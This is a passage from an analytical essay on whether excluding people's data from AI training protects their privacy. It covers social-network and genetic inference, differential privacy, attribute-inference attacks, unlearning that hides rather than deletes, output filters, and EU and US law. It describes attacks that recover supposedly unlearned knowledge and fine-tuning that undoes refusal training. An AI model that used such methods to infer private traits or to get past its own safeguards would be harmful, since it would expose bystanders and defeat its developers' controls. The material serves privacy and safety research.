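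Given a person's past tweets, the uncertainty about their next word averaged about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among roughly 100 equally likely words out of a typical vocabulary of 5,000. An ideal predictor could then be right about 53% of the time. A single contact's tweets usually gave less information, but those of eight or nine contacts together gave as much as the person's own. Extrapolating to more contacts, Bagrow and colleagues estimated that accuracy could reach at most 60.8% using only contacts' tweets and 64.0% using the person's own tweets as well. They conclude that a platform could keep about 95% of the achievable accuracy after someone deletes their account.

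That figure understates the effect of exclusion, because much of the accuracy has nothing to do with knowing the person. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with strangers, or with random tweets from the same hours, the ceiling was still 51.2%, because people use the same common phrases and discuss the same news. The full data raises the ceiling 12.8 points above that baseline, and leaving out the person's own tweets lowers it by 3.2 points. Exclusion therefore removes a quarter of the advantage, although that is only a twentieth of the total accuracy, and friends' tweets still supply most of the advantage.

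These percentages are also upper limits on what any method could achieve, not results from a working one. The contacts wrote their tweets while the person was on Twitter and talking to them. Bagrow and colleagues found that contacts who mentioned the person often were more informative, and they acknowledge that someone's absence could change what friends write. A model trained after a person opts out may still learn from years of these earlier conversations, which would not exist if the person had never joined.

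### Relatives' DNA

In genetics, other people's data can reveal facts about one identifiable person. Iceland is unusually well suited to this because its people descend from a small group of early settlers and, according to Techdirt's *Should People Be Told Key Results Of Genetic Tests They Never Took?* (2015), many families can trace their ancestry back a thousand years. The company deCODE Genetics combined these family trees with DNA from volunteers and estimated the genes of relatives who had not taken part.

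The method works because a child inherits half of each parent's DNA. Samples volunteered by two children cover three quarters of a parent's DNA on average, and samples from three cover seven eighths. Samples from brothers, sisters and cousins add more. Geneticists call this imputation too, but it uses data from particular relatives as well as population averages.

In 2013, *The Scientist* reported that deCODE had estimated the genes of relatives of 120,000 volunteers and had published six papers using this approach. In some cases the company could link the estimates to hospital records. It then asked for permission to estimate the genes of 280,000 Icelanders, living and dead, who had never agreed to take part, and to link those estimates to hospital records. Iceland's data protection authority refused, saying the company would have to get these people's consent first (Kaiser, 2013, *Pioneering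 Icelandic Genetics Company Denied Approval for Data-Mining Plan*).

The regulator required consent for information that deCODE had calculated rather than collected. Its decision restricted what the company could do with the estimates, but the relatives' DNA remained just as informative. When The New York Times (2015) interviewed deCODE's founder, Kári Stefánsson, two years later, the company had full genomes from about 10,000 Icelanders and partial genetic data on 150,000 more. Its researchers said they could work out the full genomes of people they had never examined.

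According to ECOticias' *Genome study predicts DNA of the whole of Iceland*, deCODE's data could identify about 2,000 Icelanders with a mutation in the BRCA2 gene that sharply raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Stefánsson was negotiating with the health authorities because it was unclear whether the company could warn people who had never asked for a test.

### How good the predictions are

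Many of these predictions are weak, and some barely beat the base rate. In the invented town, predicting "yes" for everyone with the sign and "no" for everyone else is right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for predicting "no" for everyone.

The results from Friendster have the same weakness. In one of the simulations, the classifier was right about 52% of the outsiders who had at least one friend on the network. But straight men made up 47% of the users who had stated an orientation, so always guessing "straight man" might have been almost as accurate. Among users who hid their orientation, the classifier identified only 2% to 4% of the gay women. For gay women outside the network, its predictions did not significantly improve as the network grew. On Twitter, the predicted city was wrong two times out of three.

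Critics of exclusion reply that accuracy averaged over everyone is a poor measure of accuracy for the people with confident predictions. In the invented town, the trait is nearly six times as likely for the 1,050 people with the sign, even though overall accuracy hardly changes. On Friendster, the classifier rarely labeled anyone a gay woman, but with enough disclosure up to 60% of those labels were correct, although gay women made up only 2% of the users it had to classify.

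*You are Who You Know and How You Behave* (Gong and Liu, 2016) combined the friendships of 1.1 million Google+ users with the apps, books and films those users had reviewed. For 57% of the users it targeted, the method correctly named a city where they had lived. When limited to the half of users with the most confident predictions, it was right more than 90% of the time. An advertiser or a fraudster doesn't need an answer for everyone and can ignore the uncertain cases.

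A wrong guess can also do harm. The police may detain Ben because of his tattoo even if he never belonged to a gang. Barocas and Nissenbaum warn that uncertain inferences become a serious threat to privacy once organizations are confident enough to act on them. A real platform might also guess more accurately than these researchers did. Sarigol and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, and Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports that Garcia used only the most basic public information so that nobody could misuse his work. He showed that platforms could build shadow profiles, but he did not show that any of them do.

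The reply is convincing for people who leave observable traces. The people in Gong and Liu's study had publicly visible friends and reviews, and the retailer Target had its customers' shopping records. The reply is much less convincing when a model's user knows nothing about the person, or when the fact doesn't follow a pattern. A person's phone number, for example, can't be inferred from data about strangers, although it may appear in a friend's contact list.

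Most of these predictions also came from classifiers that researchers trained on labeled examples to predict a single trait. A language model would have to pick up the same patterns from scattered text while learning to predict words. Wei and colleagues' test with usernames suggests that it may not always do so.

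## The case that what remains is not the group's data

Some researchers accept that platforms could build shadow profiles of people who never joined, but deny that this means exclusion has failed. They argue that when a model predicts something about a person whose data it wasn't trained on, the prediction comes from a pattern in the population. Such patterns, they say, are what statistics is meant to find, and belong to nobody in particular. On this view, a data collector wrongs a person only through what that person's own record adds to the result, so someone whose record is missing has not been wronged. The argument comes from research on statistical databases, such as census tables.

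### A goal that no useful database can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the strict goal that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that an observer could not learn without it. Applied to exclusion, this goal would mean that a model never helps its users learn anything new about the people whose data its developer excluded.

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork presents a proof, developed with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet this goal. In her example, the height of the broadcaster Terry Gross is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman has learned relatively little, but with the database they can work out her exact height, whether or not the database includes her.

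The general proof turns such a hint into a code. Suppose the secret is the number 47, and the database will publish an average whose last two digits, 85, nobody can predict. Someone who knows both numbers adds them, drops the hundreds and passes on the result, 32. On its own, 32 fits every possible secret equally well, but anyone who can look up the average can undo the sum and recover 47. The same method works with any database whose answers are unpredictable enough to hide the secret, and a database with entirely predictable answers would be useless.

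The hint is contrived, because whoever writes it must already know the secret. Still, the proof rules out the strongest promise a developer could make about exclusion. People learn new things from any useful model, and any of those things, combined with a hint, might reveal a secret about someone who isn't in its training data.

### Smoking causes cancer

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives a more natural example. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up whether or not she took part. The harm therefore comes from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding also helps her, because it leads her to join a program for quitting. Dwork concludes that a privacy rule should protect Mary from harm caused by taking part, without suppressing the study's conclusions.

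The US Census Bureau released demonstration data from a new system for the 2020 census that adds random noise to published tables. Kenny and colleagues used the data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions appeared to be as accurate as those made from the 2010 census data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the system had worked as intended. It is supposed to hide individual answers while preserving the statistical relationship between name, place and ethnicity, and they argued that calling that relationship a privacy violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

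They add that the prediction isn't really about the voter, because it can change when the voter moves across the country. But a doctor's diagnosis also changes when the symptoms change, and it is still about the patient. Their stronger point is that no voter could have prevented the prediction by leaving the census form blank.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes two ways to measure privacy loss. A traditional test compares what an observer knows about a person before and after a data release. By that test, Mary loses privacy when the observer learns that smoking causes cancer. Dwork instead compares the release with one that leaves out Mary's record.

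### A promise about one record

Differential privacy is the mathematical form of that comparison. A randomized procedure K satisfies it if the following holds for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

K could be the calculation behind a published table, or the training of a model, in which case its result is the model's parameters. Pr is probability, which comes from randomness in K. S can be any set of results, such as all those that would lead an insurer to turn Mary down. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee, and e is about 2.718. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so if Mary's chance of refusal is 10% without her record, it is at most about 11% with it. Because D and D′ can be swapped, it is also at least about 9%.

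A statistician can keep this promise by adding noise to the counts. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise with a typical size of 1/ε, or 10 when ε = 0.1, is enough. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 smokers in a study develop cancer, compared with 100 of 10,000 nonsmokers. An error of about 10 in each count hides whether Mary is among the 1,500, but anyone can still see that smokers get cancer far more often.

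If D′ is the dataset without Mary's record, K(D′) is the result of excluding her. Differential privacy therefore guarantees people who stay in the data roughly the outcome they would have had if they had left. Because this definition measures privacy loss against exclusion, nothing a model infers about an excluded person can count as a loss of privacy.

Differential privacy's guarantee also covers groups, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. Changing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so changing k people's records can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

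| People in the group (k) | Factor at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 148 |
| 100 | about 22,000 |

A factor of 22,000 gives no protection, because an outcome with a 1 in 22,000 chance without the group's records could be certain with them. The factor is only an upper limit, so the real effect may be much smaller. To bring the factor back to 1.1 for a hundred people, the statistician would have to set ε to 0.001. The typical error in each count would then be 1,000, ten times the number of nonsmokers with cancer in the invented study.

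Dwork expects differential privacy's protection to break down as groups grow, and she doesn't regard this as a defect, because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. Guaranteeing privacy to each individual therefore does little to hide a population's patterns, which don't depend on any one member. A developer who used differential privacy to train an image model on pictures of children could protect each child's picture and still teach the model what children look like, which is the knowledge that developers try to withhold when they leave out all children.

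### Testing whether a guess comes from the record or the population

If proponents of this view are right, attackers who use a model to guess people's traits should do about as well on people outside the training data as on people in it. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) ran the key early experiment in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*. They used 925,128 records of patients at 441 Texas hospitals and about 1.7 million records from a 2019 US Census Bureau survey. They drew 50,000 records at random from each source and trained a separate small neural network on each sample. The hospital model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone, and the census model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year.

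Jayaraman and Evans then simulated attackers who knew everything about 10,000 people in the training data except one trait. The attackers had to name the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic in the hospital data, or Asian in the census data. They were scored by precision, the share of those 100 guesses that were right. Random guessing would score about 28% on the hospital data and about 6% on the census data, because those were the shares of Hispanic and Asian people in each.

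One attacker used only imputation, training a separate network on a sample of other people's complete records. A second also queried the model, filling in "Hispanic" on each person's record and checking how confident the model then was in the procedure the person had undergone. A third measured the activity of the ten neurons inside the model that best matched the trait. The second and third attackers combined these results with imputation. The table gives the precision for the hospital data by the number of complete records the attacker held.

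| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no access to the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Queries to the model, plus imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| View inside the model, plus imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Access to the model made almost no difference to an attacker with 5,000 records, because the attacker had already learned what the model had about how ethnicity relates to the other traits. An attacker who relied only on queries scored 28%, no better than random guessing. Three attacks based on earlier research often did worse than always naming the most common value, so much of the reported leakage from models was probably imputation.

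With 50 records, the attacker who could see inside the model was right about twice as often as the one who relied on imputation. In the census data, the gap was widest at 500 records, where the attack that used only the model's internals scored 82% and imputation scored 25%. Imputation scored higher on the census data with 50 records (55%) than with 500, which suggests that the method was unreliable on small samples and that a better one would have narrowed the gap. Even so, an attacker who knows little about a population can learn a lot about it from a model.

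Jayaraman and Evans next tested whether exclusion protected the most exposed patients. On average, they found 38.6 patients whom an attacker could identify as Hispanic by looking inside the model but not by imputation. They removed those patients' records and retrained the model. Of the 38.6, 23.4 were still exposed, and another 10.8 patients were newly exposed. Exclusion may have helped some of the patients who were no longer exposed, but part of the change is probably chance variation between training runs. The attackers' overall precision did not clearly change.

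They also trained models with differential privacy, at ε = 1. The attacker who looked inside the model was then about as precise for people in the training data as for people outside it, at 49% and 48% for patients and 88% and 89% for the census. Differential privacy limits that gap by design, so this comparison can't establish that ordinary training exposes both groups equally. The retraining test is better evidence of that. The noise added for privacy did not make the attacks less successful overall, even though it cut the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%.

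Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the attacks revealed information about the population, not the individual records, and that nobody can prevent this kind of inference by withholding their own data. Their experiment supports the first conclusion, but it removed only a few members of the group, and the retrained hospital model still learned from thousands of other Hispanic patients. They did not test leaving out every Hispanic patient. Their networks were also tiny compared with a language model and learned from tables instead of text.

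Research on language models has kept the distinction. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) separate a model that repeats its training text, which they call a data store, from one that works out a person's age or location from innocuous details, which they call an inference engine. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. About 92% dealt with memorized training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8% dealt with inference, leaks by AI agents or the gathering of scattered public facts. They think this is the wrong balance. They accept the distinction but not the conclusion that inference is harmless, because they count an inference about a bystander as a privacy incident.

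### Correlated records

Kifer and Machanavajjhala objected that differential privacy protects people only if their records are unrelated. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) adapt an example from that work. Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's health status affects her own answer and, through inheritance, Byron's. The result therefore contains a "double dose" of information about her, and the limit on what an observer can learn about her status is weaker than the privacy parameter ε suggests.

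The effect grows with the number of relatives who take part. Imagine ten family members who either all have a condition or all lack it, and an observer who considers the two equally likely. If only one of them takes part in a survey with ε = 0.1, the result can raise the observer's estimate that they have the condition from 50% to at most about 52.5%. If all ten take part, the estimate can reach about 73%. At ε = 1, the ten together have no meaningful protection, because the result can multiply the observer's odds by up to about 22,000.

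*Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that an observer can also infer a hidden friendship between two users from the friends they have in common. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) still repeats the objection that differential privacy's original guarantee is meaningful only for independent records. It also lists stricter versions that match the noise to the correlation between records, which requires knowing how strong that correlation is.

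Tschantz and colleagues reply that the objection confuses association with causation. If a scientist could change Ada's answer in the database without changing her health or Byron's, the probability of any result would shift by at most a factor of e^ε, however closely the two are related. Differential privacy limits only what Ada's answer causes, not everything associated with it, so it requires no assumption about other people.

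They connect this to a distinction that Frank McSherry, who helped develop differential privacy, draws between "secrets about you" and "secrets from you". Ada's health is a secret about her, while her survey answer is a secret from her, the kind that differential privacy protects. If Ada stays out of the survey, her answer has no effect, but Byron's answer still carries information about her health.

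The reply settles the mathematical dispute, but it is little help to Ada if she stayed out to keep her health private. It also assumes that each person supplies one record and controls it, which is rarely true of training data from the web. A telephone number may appear on a dozen directory sites, none of which its owner wrote. If the developer applies differential privacy to each page separately, the dozen pages count as a group of twelve, so at ε = 1 the factor for the number is e^12, or about 160,000.

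### When the pattern itself is the risk

Cormode (2011), in *Personal privacy vs population privacy*, tested whether differential privacy prevents accurate guesses about private traits. He built a classifier from differentially private data, and it inferred the traits accurately on realistic data. Critics had faulted older anonymization methods for allowing such inferences. Cormode found that guesses from differentially private data could be about as accurate as guesses from data that met one of those older standards. If such inferences count against the older methods, it is hard to see why they shouldn't count against differential privacy.

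The specialists in the census dispute would say that it shouldn't count against either, because inference from a population is science. Jayaraman and Evans take a middle position. A model that contains the pattern adds no risk if the pattern is already public. If it isn't, releasing the model gives attackers something they lacked, and being absent from the training data doesn't protect the person they target. The 50-record column of their table supports this, since it describes attackers who couldn't have learned the pattern well on their own.

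Much of the smoking example's appeal comes from details that have nothing to do with the definition of differential privacy. The finding is public and saves lives, and Mary can use it herself. Target's rule for spotting pregnant customers was secret and served the company. Both patterns come from other people's records, and neither depends on whether Mary or any one customer took part, so differential privacy treats them alike. The differences lie in who uses the pattern, on whom and for what purpose.

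Writers on group privacy object to counting wrongs one person at a time. If a model learns a harmful rule from 10,000 people, no single person's record made a difference. Adding up these negligible contributions suggests that the data had no effect, but the model could not have learned the rule without it. Ben, in Viljoen's tattoo example, contributed no data at all.

Defenders of population inference can reply that a right for each individual could never have prevented this, so its failure is no argument against it. They can add that a group may be worse off if nobody studies it. If medical researchers left out everyone in Mary's position, she would keep her lower premiums but never learn that she should quit. Both replies have force, but they don't settle who should decide whether a model may learn about a group. Viljoen argues that the decision should be collective, while some lawyers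 propose rights over the inferences themselves.

### Whose data, or what the model knows

Excluding a person's record removes the facts that appear only there, so for those facts this view does answer the question of what a model still knows. Its proponents concede that the model can still have knowledge about the group and infer its members' attributes, but they argue that nobody in the group is entitled to object. That changes the question from what the model can output to whose data it learned from. If a parent wants no model to be able to depict children, telling them that a model learned from other people's pictures doesn't answer whether it can depict children.

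The argument does support using imputation as the baseline for judging guesses about individuals. Without it, Jayaraman and Evans would have mistaken much ordinary imputation for leakage.

The argument also doesn't cover facts about one person that appear in other people's data. When Bob repeats Alice's secret in his own messages, an opt-out rule doesn't treat those messages as hers. But a model that learns the secret from them has learned a fact about Alice, not a pattern in a population like the link between smoking and cancer. Training with differential privacy would protect Alice better than excluding her messages would, because it limits the influence of every contributor, including Bob. That protection weakens as more people repeat the secret.

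Relatives' DNA falls between the two cases. An estimate of a parent's genes based on DNA from three of their children is far more specific than any statistic about Icelanders. The defense of population inference is convincing when a pattern comes from thousands of strangers, but much less so when the information comes from three children or one friend.

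## The case that limits belong on outputs and uses

Leaving Alice's messages out of the training data won't protect her secret if a model can learn it from Bob's. Wherever the model learned the secret, a developer could stop the model from repeating it, and a law could limit what anyone does with it. Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue in detail for looking beyond the training data. They write about unlearning, but they also consider a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, so much of their argument applies to exclusion too.

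### Why removal gives no guarantee about outputs

The argument starts from a distinction between *observed* information, which appears in the training data, and *latent* information, the patterns a model learns from many examples. Deleting one picture from a dataset doesn't remove a pattern, because thousands of other pictures may support it.

Suppose a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from a dataset and retrains an image model. The remaining data may still include people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, and the model may still draw a figure that a court would find too similar to the original. The developer could also remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but the model would lose much that nobody wanted to remove. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious place to stop between these extremes.

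Requests from real people raise the same difficulty. If someone asks a developer to remove pictures of them, the developer has to decide whether that includes family photos and street scenes with the person in the background. Keeping those pictures leaves the person in the data, but removing them also removes relatives who may have been happy to stay.

Their phone number example is weaker. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like might generate a particular number even if the developer removed every copy of it. But a model that has only the three-digit area code must guess the other seven digits, with about a one in ten million chance of getting them right. Exclusion can't make that output impossible, but the possibility of a lucky guess isn't evidence that the model has any information about the number's owner. The Spiderman example is different because many other pictures show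 what he looks like.

Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do. Besides the gap between removal and outputs, they point out that a model differs from its outputs. In their example of the health guess, the user's prompt supplied part of the answer. Outputs also differ from how people use them. A chatbot that correctly says when a school day ends gives the same answer to a parent and a stalker, and neither excluding data nor filtering outputs can distinguish between them.

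The other two mismatches are reasons not to rely on output limits alone. If a law requires a company to delete the data itself, suppressing outputs does not meet that requirement. Removing or suppressing one set of facts can also change a model's answers about others.

The remedy someone needs therefore depends on their complaint. If a company used their data without consent, removing it may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about them from data that others agreed to share. If they fear that strangers will learn where they live, they need the model to be kept from revealing their address, whatever data it came from.

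### How suppression works

A developer can suppress an answer by changing the model or by adding checks around it. Refusal training changes the model by teaching it to reply "I don't know". Ren and colleagues also describe methods that teach a model to give plausible but wrong answers, which make the suppression harder to notice. When the question is about a real person, this could replace a privacy problem with false statements about them.

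Other methods don't change the model's parameters. A program can compare each prompt with a store of protected material and, if it finds a match, add an instruction to keep that material confidential. An output filter checks the answer, and may run a classifier on the whole text or block words that match the protected material exactly or in meaning.

The simplest filter blocks a name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after the chatbot falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was David Mayer, a name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it, and the filter may miss an answer that identifies the person by their job and town.

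Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when the answers it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and 1,000 of them reveal someone's private details. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would miss 50 revealing answers and block about 100,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the answers it blocked would be harmless. A stricter setting would catch more revealing answers but also block more harmless ones.

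Filters also need information about what they block. A filter that blocks Spiderman has to contain information about what he looks like, so the system still has that information even if the image model doesn't. To filter out personal data, a company may have to keep the facts that someone asked it to forget. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves that others might share without consent, so it could recognize and remove copies.

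A refusal can also hide knowledge that the model still has. Ren and colleagues note that a model may fail to give an answer while still assigning it a high probability. They also describe an experiment in which the researchers used gradient ascent to make a model forget some invented authors. Inside the model, the material about those authors formed a cluster far from material it had never seen. If the model had forgotten the authors, it should have treated the two alike. It seemed instead to have learned to recognize the targeted material and respond as if it had never seen it.

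### Testing whether unlearning deletes or hides

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in image classifiers. They started with a model already trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories of pictures. They fine-tuned it on two smaller datasets with ten classes each, then used 12 methods to make it forget one class, birds in one dataset and gas pumps in the other.

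The researchers examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. They picked the features that best identified the chosen class. Switching these off in the original model lowered its accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points, but changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

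The researchers then showed pictures of the forgotten class to both the original and the unlearned model. In the unlearned model, they replaced the value of each chosen feature with

new value = u + α(o − u)

Here u is the feature's value in the unlearned model and o is its value in the original. They passed the result through the unlearned model's remaining layers and counted how often the model predicted the class correctly. They argued that a high score meant the method had hidden the class instead of deleting it.

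The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for four of the methods. The restored figures are the highest from the three layers tested.

| Method | Birds, unlearned | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, unlearned | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the ready-made model without the class | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Training on random labels for the class | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
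| Weakening parameters important to the class | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| Resetting some layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For eight of the 12 methods, restored accuracy was above 80% in at least one layer on both datasets. Training on random labels and resetting layers both reduced accuracy to zero, so they looked equally successful from outputs alone, but the restoration test fully distinguished them.

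Retraining did so badly because it started from the ready-made model, so the remaining data still included the many kinds of birds in that model's own training data. The result is a warning to developers who exclude a group only from the data they add to a ready-made model, but it isn't evidence against retraining from scratch.

The test may also exaggerate how much the models retained. With α set to 1, the formula would copy the original model's values, but Jang and colleagues set it to 10, which overshoots them by nine times the difference. The retrained model had also never seen a picture labeled "bird" during fine-tuning. Its earlier training explains why it had features for birds but does less to explain how it connected them to that label, so the intervention may have supplied part of the answer. Ren and colleagues report a similar problem in language models, where some attacks are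 strong enough to produce answers that a model never learned.

A score of zero is ambiguous too, because resetting layers may have broken the link between the features and the label while leaving traces of the class in earlier layers. The study also covered only whole classes of images, which is closer to group knowledge than to facts about one person, and the restoration required access to the original model. Still, the study shows that a model can fail every question about a class and retain internal features that help identify it. A company can therefore use an output test to learn what its users are likely to see, but not to establish that the information is gone.

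### Legal duties about data

Article 17 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organization erase their data, for example if they withdraw consent or the organization used it unlawfully. Article 21 lets them object when a company relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis for using personal data without consent if people's rights don't outweigh the company's reasons. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

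Lawyers still disagree about whether the right to erasure covers a trained model as well as its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, addressed part of the question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The Board said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining the training subjects' personal data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to decide this case by case. If a model isn't anonymous, data protection law may apply to the model itself.

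The opinion treats exclusion as one of several ways to reduce the risk. A developer can skip websites that object to automated copying of their pages, and leave out publications that might expose particular people or groups to abuse. It can also keep an opt-out list, or wait between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object. Offering everyone an unconditional opt-out goes further than Article 21 requires.

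If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the order is proportionate. They may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining the model.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), and public consultation ended on October 30. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), developers that filter data, offer opt-outs and take steps against memorization have a better chance of justifying scraping under legitimate interest. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out that the draft acknowledges how hard it is to make a model unlearn something,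 but argues that its requirements don't always allow for that difficulty.

EU governments want to make the legal basis for training more explicit. On October 21, 2026, they agreed on a proposed GDPR article that would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this is only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The privacy campaign group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The text refers to the right to object, but noyb says that right would apply anyway. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has trained on the data, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution.

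In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services aimed at children under 13, and services that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. When the Federal Trade Commission updated its rule under the act in 2025, it said companies need separate parental consent to share a child's data with others for training AI. The act covers information that services collect from children, so it generally doesn't apply to a photo of a child that a parent posts.

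The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy any algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. Such orders remove the benefit a company gained from breaking the rules, but they don't stop it from training a new model on lawful data and learning much the same about children in general.

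### Legal duties about outputs

Courts and regulators can also require a company to withhold information it still has. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to stop its European sites from showing certain search results about people, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures developers can use to reduce risks to people.

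The board's test for anonymity covers only people whose data went into training, which leaves a gap for those who were excluded. The opinion notes that developers often design models to make inferences about other people. If a developer leaves out all of Alice's data, its model could pass the test and still help someone guess her health. The GDPR applies when a company enters Alice's details into such a model, so she would be relying on rules about how companies use models.

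California's privacy regulators treat inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. Bogen and colleagues distinguish a stored inference, which the company can delete, from a model's ability to make the same inference again. They think output suppression may be more appropriate for addressing that ability.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) proposed a broader rule in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argue that European law gives people much less control over what organizations infer about them than over the data organizations collect. Their rule covers inferences that harm someone's privacy or reputation, and ones that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before making such an inference, an organization would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to its purpose,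 and how reliable the data and methods are. The person could challenge the inference afterward.

Under such a rule, the retailer Target would have had to justify using shopping habits to guess that a customer was pregnant, regardless of whose records revealed the pattern. The police, if the rule applied to them, would have had to justify treating Ben's tattoo as evidence that he belonged to a gang. The proposal addresses the harm more directly than an opt-out does. It would probably do less about a private person who asks a chatbot to guess a neighbor's health, because that person has no compliance department and may never tell the neighbor.

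Bogen and colleagues doubt that technical methods will ever achieve full compliance. They suggest that regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps to remove specified data and suppress related outputs, without seeking huge fines whenever something similar gets through. This approach is realistic about the technology, but the affected person still bears the remaining risk, and its value depends on how much effort regulators consider reasonable.

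### Models that anyone can download

Defenders of exclusion reply that a filter protects people only while someone runs it. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can check every prompt and answer. If it publishes the parameters for anyone to download, others can run the model without the filter. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that a downloadable model can't enforce such limits on its own, so each developer who builds a service with it has to add them. The EDPB notes that output measures may not reduce the risk of extraction by someone with direct access to the model.

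Refusal training remains in a model's parameters after download, but further training may undo it. Ren and colleagues review studies in which further training on harmless data brought back information that a model had supposedly unlearned. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood further training for much longer. This is a strong argument for filtering specialist knowledge out of the training data when a model will be downloadable.

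The argument is weaker for attribute inference, which exclusion doesn't prevent unless it also removes the patterns a model learns from other people's data. Output filters don't prevent it either if someone runs a downloaded model without them. A law could still punish a company that acts on the inference, but regulators would first have to find out about it.

Output limits work sooner than exclusion when someone objects after a model's release. The operator of a hosted chatbot can start filtering that person's address the same day, whereas excluding the address from training data won't help until the developer trains another model. Neither measure changes copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

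## Whether a filter can find the whole group: children in image models

Training data matters more for image models that people can download and run without output filters. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) recommends checking prompts and outputs for abusive content only for closed models. It says developers of open models should make "best efforts" to keep pictures, videos and voice recordings of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Removing known abuse images isn't enough, because a model can combine depictions of children with adult sexual content.

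Thorn expects this separation to have a large effect, but warns that removing too much data could weaken a model at unrelated tasks. It also warns that automated detectors may be biased, for example by finding abuse images of light-skinned children more often than those of dark-skinned children. If a filter for all children had the same bias, dark-skinned children would be overrepresented in the images it missed.

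In April 2024, Thorn (2024) announced that Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI had committed to the principles behind this guidance. Amazon and Invoke have made the same commitment. The shared pledge is looser than the recommendation, because it commits companies to "addressing the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in training data but doesn't specify how. Stability AI went further in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* and promised to separate the two. Meta (2024) said it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

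*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) contains the companies' own accounts of their first year, which Thorn did not verify. Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios, said it separates children from sexual content. Its detector for sexual content was about 95% accurate, but its age estimation was generally less accurate. Mistral AI, which had no image-generating models of its own, said it removes all nudity from the images it collects. Google, Meta and OpenAI described removing abusive material from training data, but not separating children from adult content. Thorn's summary of the year, also titled *Safety by Design* (2025), called for more companies to guard against models combining the two.

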